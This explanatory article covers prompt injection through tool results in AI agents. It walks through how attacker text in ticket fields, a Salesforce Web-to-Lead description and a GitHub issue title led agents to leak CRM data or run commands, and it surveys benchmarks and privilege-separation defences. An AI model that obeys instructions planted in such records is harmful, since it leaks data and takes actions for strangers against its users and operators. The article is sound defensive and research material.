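# Prompt injection through tool results: free text, typed fields and advisory safeguards

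## How text from an application's records reaches a model

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker writes text that the software will later pass to the model, and the model acts on it as though the developer or the user had given the order. The risk is greatest with AI agents, programs in which a model chooses actions, such as sending an email, changing a database record or running a command, and ordinary code carries them out. Each available action is called a tool, and the data it returns is the tool result. Much of that data comes from application state, the records a program holds at a given moment. These records include support tickets, form entries, file names and logs, and strangers write much of the text in them.

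The developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), a day after Riley Goodside posted examples. Goodside's prompts told OpenAI's GPT-3 model to translate a passage that contained a conflicting instruction, and the model followed that instruction instead. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* says the flaw was privately reported to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, four months before Willison named it.

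In those early cases the attacker typed the hostile text into the program. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker without that access can plant text where an application will probably retrieve it, such as in a web page, an email or a code repository. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against several systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Every attack through a tool result is indirect. Research has also shifted toward indirect injection. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 attack papers in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, and 20 of them study it.

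### One turn of an agent

Suppose a support worker asks an agent to deal with ticket 4127. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop that follows for the company's Claude models. Other providers' loops differ mainly in naming.

1. The application sends the model the worker's request, together with a list of tools and the arguments each one takes.
2. The model outputs a structured request: the name of a tool that fetches tickets, and the number 4127. It then stops. The model never runs anything itself.
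3. The application's code reads the request, queries the ticket database and gets a record back.
4. The code turns the record into text and wraps it in a block that marks it as a tool result.
5. The application sends the model a new request, which contains the original messages, the model's own output and the tool result.
6. The model continues from there, either with another tool call or with an answer to the worker.

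The record loses its structure in step 4. In the database, the ticket's status and body are in separate columns with separate rules. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the result goes back as a plain string or a list of content blocks holding text, images or documents, inside a message whose role is "user". MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open standard that programs use to offer tools to AI models, also lets a tool return its result as text. Field names usually survive the conversion, but only as part of the text.

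OpenAI (2025) published the format its gpt-oss models use, which shows what the model receives at step 5. The whole conversation becomes one string, in which the developer's instructions, the user's question, the model's earlier reasoning and the tool's output follow one another. Special markers open and close each message and label its role. The string ends with the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model continues from there.

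The next tool call therefore depends on everything in that string, including the customer's words. The application resends the conversation on each round, so a ticket that the agent read at its second step is normally still in the model's input at the ninth.

### Labels without a boundary

Developers train models to respect role markers. When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks system messages first, then developer, user, assistant and tool messages. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* recommends putting third-party content only in tool results, because Claude is trained to treat instructions there with scepticism. This training only makes a model tend to respect the markers. They are not a security boundary, because no separate component stops a tool result from influencing what the model writes next.

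Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs part of the input as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the input separately so that the database cannot execute the input. In 2022, Willison hoped for a language model that would likewise accept instructions and data as two separate parameters, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling this extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

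The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached much the same view. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and that this operation does not distinguish data from instructions. He thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does, and advises designers to treat the model as "inherently confusable".

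Experiments inside the models support him. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations to identify which role a model assigns to each token. They used the same neutral text inside different role markers, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then marked text written in the style of a user's message as tool output. In three of the models, style outweighed the label, and the classifiers put the text at 79 to 88 per cent user text and under 20 per cent tool text. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the classifiers measured the least role confusion to 70 per cent where they measured the most.

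Training helps models resist injection. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, ordinary injections succeeded against most models in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts. They attribute such results to models recognising familiar attacks, and cite other teams' findings that human testers routinely break models with near-perfect benchmark scores. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who keeps trying new wording. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering practice but do not create a hard security boundary.

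### A support ticket, field by field

If labels are unreliable, it matters who wrote each part of a tool result and what that part can hold. The ticket below has seven fields. It is modeled on help-desk records from Freshdesk and Zendesk, with an added error message like one a program might attach when it files a bug report.

| Field | Who can write it | What it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Id | The ticket system | A whole number |
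| Status | Staff and the system; in some set-ups the reporter, within limits | Open, Pending, Resolved or Closed |
| Creation date | The ticket system | A date and time |
| Reporter's display name | The reporter | Any string |
| Title | The reporter | Any string |
| Body | The reporter | Any string, often long, sometimes with HTML formatting |
| Error message | The failing program, which may repeat what someone typed into it | Any string |

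Zendesk lets anonymous users create tickets unless an administrator turns the option off. An anonymous user supplies the name, subject and comment, so someone without an account can put text into three fields that an agent will read.

The id, status and date fields cannot hold a sentence. A reporter who could change the status would still have to pick one of four values, which Freshdesk stores as the numbers 2 to 5. The wrong value can mislead an agent, for example by making an unsolved ticket look closed, but it cannot contain new instructions.

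The other four fields are free text, and developers are rarely suspicious enough of two of them. A developer who worries about the body of a ticket may think of the display name as a mere label, but the type "string" does not restrict it to names. Zendesk's sample request fills the field with "Anonymous customer", so the field would presumably also accept an instruction of that length. When Willison explained SQL injection in 2022, his example of a dangerous input was a username. A false name can also do harm without containing an instruction, if the model mistakes it for a trusted colleague's (agent data injection).

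Ticket titles are no safer than descriptions. When an administrator hides the subject field from customers, Zendesk fills it with the beginning of the description. A length limit leaves an attacker less room, but the title can still hold sentences.

Error messages can include text written by whoever supplied a program's input. A programmer wrote the fixed wording, but many programs also quote the input that caused the failure. Wang and colleagues list log files among the places where published attacks hide their text. Errors in the tools themselves reach the model by the same route. When a tool fails, Anthropic has the application return the error text in the ordinary content field, with a flag beside it.

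A field's declared type is a poor guide to its risk. Zendesk declares a ticket's creation date, status and subject all as "string", but the system writes the date, the status must be one of six fixed values, and the customer writes the subject. To judge each field's risk, a developer has to know who writes it and which values the software accepts.

The person supervising the agent may not see all the text the model receives. Freshdesk stores a ticket's description as HTML, which can contain text that a browser does not display. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions invisible to a person viewing a web page could affect Bing Chat when it read that page.

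### The lethal trifecta

How much damage a hostile ticket can do depends on what else the agent is able to reach. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- the agent has access to private data;
- the agent reads content that an attacker can influence;
- the agent has some way to send data out.

A support agent easily meets all three conditions: it can look up customers' accounts, it reads what strangers write in tickets, and it sends replies. Data can also leave by routes other than an email tool. Willison counts any web request, even one that only loads an image, and any link that the agent offers a user to click.

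Removing one condition prevents this kind of theft, and the vendors whose products Willison lists usually fixed them by blocking the channel through which data could leave. This fix is harder to apply when users combine tools from different makers, because no single vendor controls the combination. Willison therefore tells these users to avoid bringing all the conditions together.

The trifecta covers theft but not other harm. An agent that cannot send anything outside the company can still delete records or close tickets on an attacker's orders. David C relays a broader rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading an anonymous ticket could then do only what an anonymous visitor could do. Common practice falls far short of this rule. Google Cloud warns that coding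 agents generally run with all their user's privileges, while the stored files and database tables they read may contain planted instructions.

### Advisory signals and enforced checks

An agent's safeguards can be advisory or enforced. An advisory signal is a warning, hint or recommendation that does not stop an action if its recipient ignores it. An enforced check is a rule in ordinary code that an action must pass before the application carries it out.

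In the ticket system, the developer's instructions can include a line telling the model that ticket text is untrusted data and must never override the worker's request. Anthropic recommends such a line, and it probably lowers the success rate of attacks. The line is advisory, so if the model follows the ticket anyway, the tool call still goes ahead.

An enforced check for the same system could compare each request for customer data with the ticket the worker has open, and reject requests for any other customer's account. Persuasive text in the ticket would not affect the result, because the code never interprets that text. The check would also block this agent's access to most of the private data, which is one part of the trifecta.

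An output schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and types a result must have, can be advisory or enforced. A developer can paste the schema into the prompt, but OpenAI cautions that this only influences the model, and that a guarantee requires code that enforces the schema while the model generates its output. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends fixed schemas and closed lists of values between the steps of a workflow because they remove the free-form channels through which an attacker could pass instructions. It adds that they greatly reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

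Some safeguards combine enforcement by code with judgement by a model or a person. Anthropic suggests having a small model screen each tool result and having the application withhold anything the model flags. Code enforces the verdict, but the model reaches it by reading text that may be hostile. Similarly, OpenAI advises having users approve every MCP operation. The operation always pauses for approval, but the quality of the decision depends on how carefully the user reads.

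### AgentDojo

To compare safeguards, researchers need a setting where an agent does realistic work and an attacker can write text in realistic places. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has become the common choice. It simulates four kinds of application, each with its own records, tools, user tasks and attackers' goals. Pairing every user task with every attacker's goal in the same application yields 629 security cases.

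| Domain | What the agent handles | User tasks | Attackers' goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Email, calendar, cloud files | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | Team messages, web pages, files | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | Flights, hotels, car hire | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | Transfers, statements | 16 | 9 | 144 |

The design closely follows the path of the ticket. The test inserts the attacker's words into placeholders in the application state, such as the text of an email. The agent calls a tool, the tool reads the state, and the framework converts the result into YAML, a plain-text layout of field names and values, for the model to read. When the run ends, ordinary code checks the state to see whether the money was transferred or the email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues used code for this check rather than a second language model because an injection that fools the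 agent might also fool the second model.

They report three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing harmful besides.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

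The figures need to be read together, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. If an agent finishes the user's task but also pays the attacker, the attack counts as a success and the agent fails on utility under attack.

In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues tested several defences on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has long been superseded, but one comparison is still useful. An advisory defence put special delimiters around each tool result and asked the model to ignore any instructions between them. Another defence, a tool filter, made the model choose the tools it needed before it saw any untrusted data, and removed its access to the rest. The filter was particularly effective, reducing the success rate of targeted attacks to 7.5 per cent. Many user tasks only required reading data, so the agent no longer had the tools the attackers needed for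 actions such as sending an email.

The filter fails when the tools for the user's task are also sufficient for the attack, as they were in 17 per cent of the cases. It also fails when the agent cannot know which tools it will need until it has read something. It does not prevent attacks that only aim to distort an answer, such as a hotel listing whose text gets that hotel recommended. A ticket written to make an agent rate it as urgent would be another such attack.

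AgentDojo remains in wide use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through it, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairings of user task and attacker's goal, up from the original 629. The main complaint, raised by Wang and colleagues, is that existing benchmarks concentrate on tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full, while real agents often have to read something before they know what to do. A defence that shuts out tool text will look better on such a benchmark than it would in a support office, where the body of the ticket describes the job. *StepGuard* (2026) therefore tests its safeguard on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks and some helpful third-party instructions that the agent should follow.

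## A Salesforce lead form and a GitHub issue title

AgentDojo's attackers write into simulated records, but two incidents from 2025 and 2026 involved products that companies and programmers were using every day. In the first, the AI security company Noma Security showed that a stranger could make an employee's agent leak customer data by filling in a sales enquiry form. In the second, someone stole a publishing credential from the makers of Cline, an AI coding tool, and used it to release an unauthorised version. The thief probably got in through the title of a GitHub issue.

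### The lead form

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their customers and sales. Companies can use its Agentforce platform to build AI agents that work with those records. A feature called Web-to-Lead connects a public form to the same database. Website visitors or people at a trade show can fill in the form without a Salesforce account, and Salesforce stores each entry as a "lead", the record of a possible customer.

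Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September under the name ForcedLeak. Nytro's forum post *ForcedLeak* (2025) reproduces Noma's full account. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on, and had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

Noma looked at five fields on the form to find one that could carry an attack.

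| Field | Maximum length in characters | Long enough, in Noma's view? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 42,000 | Yes |
| Last name | 80 | No |
| Email | 80 | No |
| First name | 40 | No |
| Company | 40 | No |

A 40-character first name field holds six or seven words, and the description field holds about 7,000. Noma wanted to give the agent several linked instructions, so its assessment applies to that kind of attack and does not show that an 80-character field is safe.

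The attack also needed an employee to ask the agent about the lead. Noma wrote a request that a salesperson might plausibly make, asking the agent to look up the lead, answer their questions and draft an email to them. This made the attack easier because the employee had told the agent to respond to whatever the form contained. The hostile description contained instructions to provide information about other leads. The agent queried the CRM, collected the leads' email addresses and put them into the web address of an image in its answer. Loading the image on the employee's screen sent the addresses to a server that Noma controlled.

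Salesforce already had an enforced check that should have stopped the last step. Its pages carried a Content Security Policy, which limits the browser to loading images from a list of allowed domains. One domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. The browser enforced the policy correctly but still allowed images from that domain because the list was out of date.

Noma's demonstration extracted only email addresses. The company says a real attacker could also have taken customers' contact details, the sales pipeline, internal communications, data from connected systems, and months or years of past interactions. How much an attacker could have reached would depend on which records a customer's agent could query. Noma does not report any theft by anyone else.

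Noma also blamed loose limits on what the agent would discuss, since it answered a general-knowledge question unrelated to sales. A stricter limit on topics would probably have made little difference, because the attack asked the agent to look up leads, which is a sales agent's ordinary work. Access rights would not have helped much either. Salesforce describes a retrieval system that returns only the records that the employee using the agent is allowed to read. This limits what an attacker can reach, but a salesperson can presumably read the whole list of leads.

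### A list of permitted destinations

Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July. It took back control of the expired domain and changed where its agents could send data. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* describes a company notice that, from 8 September 2025, administrators had to list the external domains their agents needed, and Salesforce would stop agents from generating or calling addresses on any others. *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes Salesforce as saying that the patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs".

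This fix stops the data from being sent out. It required no change to the form, and it works even if the model still misreads descriptions as instructions. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, calls the flaw a classic case of the lethal trifecta.

A list of allowed destinations creates ongoing work for customers, because an administrator must add even a harmless site before an agent can show a link to it. According to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, the documentation for a related product, that product redacts all web addresses by default, so a company that connects Google Drive must also list Google's address before it can finish bringing in its documents.

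A year later, another security company, Zenity Labs, got data out through a gap in the same control. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Zenity disclosed the attack, called SalesBleed, on 24 September 2026. As in the earlier attack, Zenity planted its text through a Web-to-Lead form, and an Agentforce agent acted on it when it processed the record. This time the agent leaked company names and deal sizes through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses, in a way that Salesforce's redaction of untrusted addresses did not catch. The victim did not have to click on anything.

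Zenity had reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished fixing the gap in its redaction on 18 August. Like the earlier repair, this one addressed how data left the system. Zenity's researchers pointed out that they could have used their text to request anything the agent's record-query tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts.

Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* lists what may be a third route, an attack called PipeLeak in which data left custom Agentforce agents by email and so bypassed the list of trusted addresses. Adversa AI sells security services and gives the case only a line, so it is weaker evidence than the other two disclosures. Still, it fits the difficulty with this kind of repair, because an agent that does useful office work tends to have several ways to send data out, and an attacker needs only one that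 the vendor has overlooked. Salesforce seems to expect more of these problems, since it told Hackread, for *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area".

### The issue title

Cline is an open-source tool that programmers install in a code editor or run from the command line. Its developers keep the code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue to report a bug or ask for a feature. On 21 December 2025, the developers added an agent to sort and answer new issues. It ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then a current Anthropic model.

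The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed within days that the agent was vulnerable. He later published his findings in *Clinejection* under his username, adnanthekhan. Cline's *Post-mortem* credits him with the discovery and gives the same explanation of the flaw.

The lead's description reached the model in a tool result, but the issue title arrived inside the developers' own instructions. Cline's developers had written a prompt template with gaps for the details of each issue, and ordinary software filled in the issue's number, title and author before the model began its work. The model therefore lacked even a role marker to show that a stranger had written the title. Nobody could have attacked the agent through the issue number, which was on a neighbouring line of the template, because GitHub assigns it and it contains only digits.

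The agent could run shell commands, read and edit files, search the web and fetch pages, and Cline had configured it so that any GitHub user could start it. On GitHub, it could write to issues but only read the code. Khan found that the only secret it could reach directly was Cline's key for using Anthropic's models.

The agent's access to a shell undid much of the benefit of its narrow GitHub permissions. GitHub lets automated jobs save time by reusing files stored in a cache, and the issue agent's job shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. Anyone who could run commands in the agent's job could leave altered files for the publishing job to load. The publishing job held credentials that could publish ordinary releases of Cline as well as test versions. Someone who reviewed only the agent's GitHub permissions would have concluded that it could not affect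 a release.

### Khan's test and the thief's release

The two first-hand accounts give this sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times to reach the company and gets no substantive reply |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in a suspicious way |
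| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous person emails Khan, claiming to hold working Cline credentials |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old credentials |
| 17 February, 3.26 am Pacific time | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program |
| 17 February, 11.23 am | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0, and soon afterwards revokes the stolen credential |

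Khan carried out only the first step of the attack. He made a copy of Cline's repository, paid for the model with his own key and gave an issue a hostile title of roughly 200 characters. Claude ran his command in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made. He worked out the remaining steps from Cline's public configuration files and his experience using the same cache technique in other projects. He did not test any of this on Cline's live repository.

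The evidence that an attacker used the same route is circumstantial but fairly strong. The failed jobs at the start of February showed signs of a cache-attack tool that Khan had released as open source, and he concluded that someone had tampered with Cline's cache. He called the issue agent the most obvious way in but said the starting point was unclear. Cline's explanation of the theft describes what an attacker "could" do with an issue title, and neither account identifies an issue that the thief opened. The AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* entry likewise describes an unknown actor who "reportedly" exploited the agent.

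There is no such doubt about the release itself. On 9 February, Cline tried to cancel the credential for npm, the registry from which programmers install the command-line program, but deleted the wrong one. Staff then checked npm's management page, which showed no active credentials. The page did not display the leaked credential, which somebody used eight days later.

The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours and contained one change, a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project. Cline compared the files and found the program itself byte-for-byte identical to the previous version. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads, which may count some people more than once. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw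 installations that day. Cline says that nobody's data was taken and that its editor extensions, which account for most of the risk Khan had warned about, were unaffected. Khan had noted that the company was celebrating five million installs.

The harm was small largely because the thief chose to add something harmless. The thief could have used the same credential to publish malicious code, and programs developers install often have access to the developers' passwords and source code.

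### Where each company made its repair

| | Salesforce, 2025 | Cline, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could write the field | Anyone who could open the form | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| How the text reached the model | The agent looked up the record | A prompt template inserted it |
| How long the text waited | Until an employee asked about the lead | Hardly at all, because a new issue started the agent |
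| What the agent could do | Query customer records and include images in its answers | Run commands, edit files, fetch web pages and write to issues |
| What researchers demonstrated | A leak of leads' email addresses | A command run in a copy of the repository |
| What an attacker did | Nothing reported | Published an unauthorised version with a stolen credential |
| Main repair | Exit route | Agent's permissions and access to the release process |

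A hostile lead can sit in the database for months, and Noma warned that it stays dormant until an employee's routine question triggers it. Noma therefore advised customers to search their existing leads as well as filter new ones. In 2025, researchers used the database service Supabase to show that a support ticket could stay dormant in the same way. Cline had no such backlog to search because each issue triggered the agent as it arrived, but this also meant that nobody at Cline had a chance to read a title before the agent did.

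The Salesforce attack, unlike Cline's, involved an employee, but this provided no protection. The employee's question caused the agent to read the hostile text, and they had no reason to open the full description first because they were using the agent to avoid reading every lead themselves.

Neither company's fix changed what the field could contain. Cline couldn't change this because GitHub decides what an issue title may contain. Cline could have left the title out of its template, but an agent that sorts issues has to read them, so the same words would have come back in a tool result. Salesforce controls its form and could shorten the description or replace part of it with closed lists, such as products and budget ranges. That would leave less room for an attack, but it would also stop customers from explaining unusual requests, which is what the description is for.

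Noma recommended strict input validation and software to detect injections. These measures would also act at the field, but they leave it as free text and try to recognise hostile entries. A filter may catch crude attempts, but the text Noma injected was partly a list of questions, which genuine customers also send.

Checking the domains an agent sends data to against a list has advantages over these options. Software can do this without judging what a stranger meant, and the check covers every field, including those in leads already in the database. A company like Salesforce can also apply it to all its customers in a single update. But the agent still follows the attacker's instructions, and the check doesn't prevent harm that stays inside the company. Noma warned that an attacker might also alter CRM records, although it did not demonstrate this.

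Cline intervened earlier in the attack chain. It removed the agent, stopped using the shared cache in any job that handles publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm credential with a system that ties each release to a specific GitHub job and code version. These changes would protect the release process from a hostile title and from many attacks that don't involve AI. Cline now says that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted input was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". This is close to the rule David C relays, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading.

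The same rule suggests using ordinary code to deny an agent access to any other record while a stranger's lead is in its context. Salesforce's reported fixes do not include this check. Noma's attack and Zenity's both depended on reading other records, so the check would have stopped them however they sent the data out. Employees would lose some convenience, because they would have to ask about the wider sales pipeline in a separate conversation that contained no stranger's text.

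Cline's users also lost the agent that answered their issues. Cline says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. Someone could still write a title that made such an agent describe a serious bug as trivial, but a maintainer could correct that by reading the issue.

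## Three agents rebuilt to pass only numbers and fixed choices

At both Salesforce and Cline, the model that read a stranger's text also chose the next action. Developers can instead use separate models for reading and acting, and restrict what the first can pass to the second. The lead form and the issue title can then stay as they are, because the model with access to tools never receives what strangers write in them.

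### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, described the arrangement that several later designs build on. One model, the planner, reads the user's request and chooses which tools to call. A separate model, the quarantined reader, handles untrusted text but has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any time. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, runs the tools and carries data between the models.

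Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The planner requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name $VAR1 and gives the planner only that name.
2. The planner asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into the reader's prompt.
3. The reader writes the summary. The controller stores it as $VAR2 and tells the planner that it is ready.
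4. The planner asks the controller to display $VAR2. The user sees the summary, but the planner never does.

The planner can pass a name like $VAR1 to a tool without reading the text it stands for. A malicious email cannot make the planner call a tool, because none of its words enter the planner's context. The email can still corrupt the summary, and Willison warned that it might persuade the user to paste private data into an attacker's website.

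The same isolation makes some tasks impossible. A support worker might ask an agent to send ticket 4127 to the billing team if the customer wants a refund, and to technical support otherwise. The planner has a handle to the ticket's body and can have the reader examine it, but the answer comes back as another handle, so the planner can move the text around but never learns which team should get the ticket. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that doesn't know which bug to fix because it cannot learn anything from bug reports.

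Willison had already allowed one exception. If the reader only sorts text into fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and then show it to the planner. He still called his overall solution "pretty bad", partly because a single programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the planner would undo all the other work. Jacob and colleagues, a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, turned his exception into a general method they call type-directed privilege separation.

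### Four permitted types

The reader may return four kinds of value to the planner. Jacob and colleagues give a reason for each:

- An integer can convey a quantity, but an instruction needs words.
- A floating-point number, which can have a fractional part, allows more values than an integer but is still only a number.
- A boolean, meaning true or false, does the same work as a choice between 1 and 0.
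- A choice from a fixed list, which programmers call an enum, does contain words, but the developer wrote all of them. An attacker may influence which one the reader picks but cannot add another.

A reply can combine several of these values. Free text from the reader must stay behind an opaque handle. The planner can send the reader any information, because the reader cannot act on anything.

Passing only numbers is less safe when their size or quantity is unlimited. Computers store text as numbers, so one enormous integer or a long list of small ones could encode a paragraph. A planner would have to decode the message before following it, which seems unlikely in ordinary use, but that doesn't guarantee safety. The design therefore caps the length of arrays. A list of three line numbers, for example, can do little except point to three lines.

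*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for agents that browse websites and sets tighter limits. Every number must have a minimum and a maximum, a list of choices can have at most ten entries, and the planner can ask about each piece of hidden text at most five times per task. Without a limit on questions, a planner could recover free text one letter at a time by asking multiple-choice questions. Designers can also base such limits on a field's capacity, the number of bits it can carry.

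These rules protect the planner only if ordinary code applies them. In Nikolić and colleagues' system, the reader writes a few sentences of reasoning and then an answer. The software discards the reasoning and forwards the answer only if it parses as the type the planner requested. An attacker who fully controls the reader still has to get past this check.

### A shopping agent

Jacob and colleagues rebuilt three agents with their method and compared each with an ordinary version. Their shopping agent worked in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products taken from real listings. The agent turned a customer's request into a search, looked through the results and bought a product. WebShop has no customer reviews, so the researchers generated some with GPT-4o, which also ran the agent.

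In the attack, a competitor tried to reduce a product's sales by adding hostile text to one of its reviews. The ordinary agent read the reviews on the same page as the product's details, so the text could influence the agent's next click.

In the rebuilt agent, the reader examines each review separately and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is to it. The planner receives the median of each score and the number of reviews, so that it can detect when there is little evidence.

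The median limits how much a single reviewer can change the score. If five reviews score 8, 8, 9, 7 and 0 for support, the average is 6.4 but the median is 8. An attacker who makes the reader return a zero therefore changes little if most of the reviews are honest, which Jacob and colleagues consider a realistic assumption. It is less safe for a new product with two or three reviews, or on a site where sellers can buy reviews in bulk.

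The redesign isolates only the reviews. The planner still appears to read the rest of the product page, including the description. On a marketplace such as eBay, sellers write the descriptions, so a developer adapting this design for such a site would need to treat them as untrusted too.

### A calendar agent

The second agent arranges meetings by email. It reads the other person's messages, checks its user's calendar, and either proposes new times or books the meeting. An attacker who emails the ordinary version can try to get it to reveal the calendar.

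For the test, Jacob and colleagues created calendars for 200 imaginary people, grouped into 100 pairs. Each calendar covered a week in one-hour slots from 8 am to 5 pm and held between 10 and 30 events. Every event's description contained a secret code. In the attack, the other person's agent answered each message with a request for the user's calendar data. The attack succeeded if the code appeared in any email the user's agent sent.

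The rebuilt version divides the work among three models:

| Model | What it reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The email thread | A list of time slots for the planner, and a free-text description behind an opaque handle |
| Planner | The proposed slots and the user's calendar | A decision to reply or to book |
| Email writer | The user's original request and the new times to propose | The reply |

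One model reads the calendar and others handle the stranger's emails, and no model receives both the calendar and the stranger's words. The stranger still learns when the user is free, which is unavoidable when arranging a meeting.

The description may hold a topic or a video link, so it has to be free text. When the planner books a meeting, it produces a template with a placeholder, and the software inserts the description without showing it to the planner. This protects the planner, but it also stores the stranger's text in the user's calendar, where another agent might read it the next day, as could happen with a hostile Salesforce lead. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists calendar events among the places where attackers can hide instructions. Every other agent with access to the calendar therefore needs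 its own protection.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues identify a further risk in email assistants that let the reader draft replies. If the reader has seen private data, it can hide that data in a draft, and the planner will send the draft by its handle without reading the contents. The calendar design avoids this because its reader has no access to the calendar.

### A bug-fixing agent

The third agent does a similar job to the agent that exposed Cline, but it fixes bugs instead of sorting bug reports. The ordinary version receives an issue's full text and can run commands and edit files. The attack placed an instruction at the end of the issue to create an unrelated file, and it succeeded if the agent's final patch included that file.

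In the rebuilt version, the reader gets the issue and a read-only copy of the code. It searches for the fault and returns a bug category from a fixed list, a file number and the affected line numbers. The file number is a position in a sorted list of the project's files, so the reader does not write out a path. It can also leave notes on its evidence, but only a human auditor reads them.

A small Python program checks the reply against the schema and adds settings such as the maximum patch size. The planner then opens the file, edits the code, runs the project's tests and submits a patch. Its prompt includes an advisory instruction to concentrate on the code around the specified lines, but no code rejects edits elsewhere. The researchers found that the planner worked better when it treated the file as a strong hint, because some bugs involve several files.

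### What the redesigns cost

Two versions of the paper give different results for the bug fixer, and the table includes both. The utility figures are for runs without attacks.

| Agent | Utility, ordinary | Utility, rebuilt | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90% | 91% | 63% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, with a bug category | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |
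| Bug fixing, with file and lines only | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

The shopping agent's utility was low mainly because WebShop's tasks are hard and the scoring was strict, and the defence contributed little. A request counted as a success only if the agent earned full marks in at least three of five attempts. An earlier agent that other researchers had trained for WebShop reached only 28.7 per cent.

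The zeros follow from the design, since the attacks depended on words that the planner never received. Measuring them checks that the researchers built the system correctly, but doesn't test how the agents would fare against someone who tried to falsify a score, a time slot or a line number.

Only the bug fixer lost much utility. A shopper mainly needs to know whether buyers liked a product, and two scores convey that well enough. A meeting request can be reduced to a few possible times. But a bug report describes what the program did and what it should have done, such as returning an empty list instead of an error when a search has no matches. The planner would get the bug's location, such as lines 40 to 44 of file 212, and perhaps its type, but would have to guess the intended behaviour from code that is already faulty. Existing tests may not help, because they may pass with the bug in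 place. Jacob and colleagues likewise blame the loss on removing the natural-language context.

The bug category may have helped, but it cannot explain all of the difference between the two versions. The ordinary agent, which doesn't use the category, also scored almost 19 points higher in one of them, so something else in the experiment must have changed. The rebuilt agent completed about a third fewer tasks than the ordinary one in the better case and about 70 per cent fewer in the worse.

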